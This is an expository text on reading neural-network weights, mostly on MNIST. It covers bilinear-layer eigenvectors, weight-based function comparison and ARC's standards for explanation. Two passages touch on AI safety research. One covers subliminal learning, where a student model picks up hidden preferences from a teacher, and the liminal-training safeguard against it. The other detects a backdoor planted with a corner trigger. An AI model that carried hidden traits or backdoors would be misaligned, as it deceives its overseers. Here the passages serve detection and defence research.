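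*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes another explanation of subliminal learning in language models. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a preference into arbitrary changes in its text, which only a student with the same weights can trace back to the preference. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. The MNIST student copies exact outputs instead of text, so the experiment has no direct equivalent of paraphrasing.

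MNIST therefore seems reliable for showing that an effect is possible in neural networks, but much less reliable for predicting when it will occur in a large model or how to prevent it. For example, a proposed safeguard called liminal training penalises the student early in training for moving away from its original outputs, then gradually removes the penalty. Other researchers had found that it suppresses subliminal learning in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's MNIST experiment it lowered the students' average accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

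By Cloud's rule, this failure counts against liminal training, but the commenter could cite liminal training as a useful idea that testing on MNIST would wrongly eliminate. Kitkana and Arora suggest that the penalty only delays the transfer, since their students learned faster as the penalty faded. Training the language models for longer after the penalty is gone would help show whether it only delays the transfer in them too.

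## Reading the weights

A network's weights determine its output for every possible image. Tests only sample those outputs, so two networks can give the same outputs on every MNIST digit and still compute different functions. The robustness proofs cover only small regions around the test digits. Somebody who understood what the weights compute could predict how the network responds to a tilted 4 or a blank frame without running it, but that understanding is hard to extract from a hundred thousand numbers.

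### Templates and hidden units

The weights of a linear classifier are easy to read. Each digit has one weight per pixel, so we can arrange its 784 weights in a 28 by 28 grid and print positive and negative ones in different colours. This picture, called a template, describes the digit's logit completely except for the constant term.

The templates don't have to look like digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two networks without hidden layers, with test accuracies of 92.50% and 92.49%. The first was trained with cross-entropy, and the second with a loss that pulls each digit's weights toward a typical image of that digit. The second network's templates are recognisable digits, with weights close to zero around the edge of the frame. The first network has stray weights there, where MNIST digits have almost no ink. Ink near the edge could therefore change the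 first network's answer but would hardly affect the second's.

In 3Blue1Brown's online lesson *Analyzing our neural network*, Grant Sanderson tried to read an MLP's hidden units in the same way. His network has two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 parameters, and classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. When he introduced it, he hoped the first layer would respond to short edges and the second to the loops and strokes they form. But when he displayed the first layer's weights as pictures, they looked almost random, with a few loose blobs.

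Part of the randomness is probably left over from the starting weights, since training does little to remove a pattern that hardly overlaps with any digit. The ReLU also makes the weights harder to interpret, because each combination of on and off units gives the network a different set of ten templates, and a picture of one unit's weights can't show how that unit works with the others.

### Replacing the ReLU with a product

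Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the ReLU problem by changing the network. In their bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

$$h_j = (w_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of products of two pixels. A logit is a weighted sum of hidden units, so it has the same form:

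$$s = \sum_i \sum_j Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

Mathematicians call this a quadratic form. The table $Q$ holds a weight for every pair of pixels, and it applies to every image because no unit switches on or off. It is still far too big to read, with 307,720 different pairs for each digit (counting each pixel's pair with itself). But we can rewrite any such form as a sum of squares:

$$s = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

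Each eigenvector $v_i$ of $Q$ has one value per pixel, so we can view it as an image. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines whether a match with that image raises or lowers the logit, and by how much.

Take an image with two pixels and a network with one hidden unit, whose output is the logit:

$$s = (x_1 + 2x_2)(2x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$$

The table $Q$ has 2 in both diagonal places and 2.5 in the other two, since the 5 is split evenly between the two orders of the pair. Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with an eigenvalue of 4.5, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with an eigenvalue of −0.5. The logit is therefore

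$$s = 4.5\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First term | Second term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.06 | −0.06 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |

The unit responds mainly to the total ink in the two pixels, which is hard to see from its weights of 1, 2, 2 and 1. Dropping the second term changes the logit by at most 0.25.

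The table also removes some differences between networks that don't affect the function. If we double the weights in the first bracket and halve those in the second, all four weights change but $Q$ and the function stay the same.

### What the eigenvectors showed on MNIST

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on MNIST and computed the eigenvectors for each digit. The leading eigenvectors mostly show a stroke typical of the digit, or the whole digit. For a 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tend to show evidence against the digit. The first such eigenvector for a 4 covers a place where ink would probably make the digit a 9.

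Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, or one test image.

Across networks from five training runs, the leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Two random directions in a space this large rarely exceed 0.1, so the networks learned much the same main patterns. At a similarity of 0.85, about 28% of each eigenvector's squared length lies outside the other's direction, so the networks could still differ on unusual images.

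The eigenvectors look different depending on how the network was trained. Adding random noise to the training images made them look more like digits, which fits the idea that ordinary training leaves unused patterns in place. Dropout made little difference. Training on digits shifted by up to seven pixels produced several eigenvectors with the same stroke at different positions, as we would expect from a network that has to learn each position separately.

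The eigenvectors help explain individual classifications. One network classified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top stroke and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2, which have more curved and slanted strokes. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network got it right only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 the least. Both explanations are weaker evidence than predictions would be, because the researchers worked them out after seeing the answers.

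Pearce and colleagues also predicted mistakes from the weights alone. They took an eigenvector for 3 and calculated a pattern, or mask, that overlaps with it but not with the other leading eigenvectors. The mask doesn't look like a 3. Adding it to test digits lowered accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the network classified many of the altered digits as 3s. The eigenvectors of a network trained without noise also had large values on some pixels near the edge that contain ink in fewer than 1% of the images. A mask restricted to those pixels alone caused many mistakes.

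Later work extends the method a little. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) uses a different nonlinearity on MNIST and finds leading eigenvectors whose cosine similarity to the bilinear ones is at least 0.95. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extracts recognisable digits from a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but the network's test accuracy is only about 85%.

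### Comparing two functions through their weights

If $Q$ describes a function completely, we can compare two functions without choosing any test images. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this for networks built from bilinear layers. For two outputs $f$ and $g$, they calculate

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}}$$

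where the averages run over images of random static with bell-curve pixel values. The similarity is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Nobody has to generate the static, because the averages follow from the weights. For two quadratic forms with tables $Q$ and $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(R) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(QR)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. If $f$ is the two-pixel logit and $g$ is the same logit without its second term, the similarity is $58.5/\sqrt{57 \times 60.75}$, or 0.994.

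Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure with a backdoor, a hidden rule that affects only marked images. They took a network trained on SVHN and trained it further on photographs, 10% of which had a small black diamond in a corner and were labelled 9. Comparing outputs on unmarked photographs did not reveal the change, but comparing the weights revealed it and traced it to the output for 9. The backdoor is similar to the rule that outputs 3 whenever all four corners contain ink.

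The measure averages over static, so two functions could have a similarity very close to 1 and still disagree on many digits. It also doesn't work for ReLU networks, and the researchers doubt that any efficient measure could offer the same guarantees for ordinary networks.

### Is there a short description to find?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording question whether this kind of search must produce something a person can understand. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Those weights contain what the network learned from its data, and there may be no short summary of them.

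The objection applies even to MNIST. A network's accuracy may come from thousands of small regularities in how people write, with no common principle behind them. Any description short enough to understand would then have to omit most of them, and so would be wrong about many digits.

Pearce and colleagues' results are a partial answer to the objection. Five eigenvectors for each digit would make 50 pictures, which a person can look through in a few minutes. But those pictures contain 39,200 pixel values, and on an unclear digit the network's answer depends on those values. A short description such as "the top stroke of a 5" doesn't determine what the network does. The researchers also measured the effect of dropping eigenvectors only on test digits, and the ones they dropped could matter more on other images. A fairly short description therefore seems possible for ordinary digits, but the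 objection still stands for the whole learned function.

We could also train networks to have simpler descriptions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies language models whose training forces most weights to zero. The remaining weights form small, readable groups, but there are still tens of thousands of them, and the models keep only some of their ability.

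Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the code and the learning rule are easier to understand than the trained weights. They surely are, but they don't help someone choose between two networks that the same code produced from different random seeds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, drops the requirement that a person understand the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to calculate what the network does. These explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. ARC thereby accepts Lillicrap and Kording's point about people, but denies that it rules out explanations altogether.

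### Testing an explanation

A good explanation should predict something its author didn't already know. We can test one by using it to predict the network's answers on new images, as Pearce and colleagues did with their masks, or by removing a component and measuring what changes. If an eigenvector detects the top stroke of a 5, removing it should lower the logit for 5 mainly on images with ink there. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another eigenvector may respond to the same stroke.

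Another test uses a network whose correct explanation is known. Pearce and colleagues trained a network to output "true" if an image resembled one particular 1, or the same 1 with ink and background swapped. The weights had only one eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, and it matched that 1. The task suits their method unusually well, because squaring gives a large value for both a strong positive match and a strong negative one. They had to train their own bilinear network because the method doesn't work on the network from the original puzzle.

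An explanation that has not passed such a test can sound convincing for the wrong reasons. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small convolutional networks as text and asked what the networks had learned to classify. Claude mistook networks trained on KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters, for MNIST networks. It correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10 and noticed that their output weights separate vehicles from animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. Its best guess was CIFAR-10 even after Ahmed shuffled the weights until the network was useless. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that Claude relied on its knowledge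 of familiar datasets to interpret the weights.

The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful or complete. ARC proposes the strict standard that an explanation should let us calculate a network's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as by running the network on random examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this standard to tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list.

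| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. In the largest, it worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden units do. One, for example, stores the largest number up to the second-to-last. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate this way, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the accuracy. The MLP with 128 hidden units has 236 times as many parameters as this 16-unit network.

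Predicting a test score from the weights is harder for MNIST than for ARC's tasks, where the numbers in the lists come from a known formula. No formula describes handwriting, so even someone who understood the weights perfectly would need a sample of digits to predict the score.

ARC's larger aim is to estimate from a network's structure how often it does something rare, without having to find an example by sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that beats sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, but that result is for the average output of untrained networks on random inputs.
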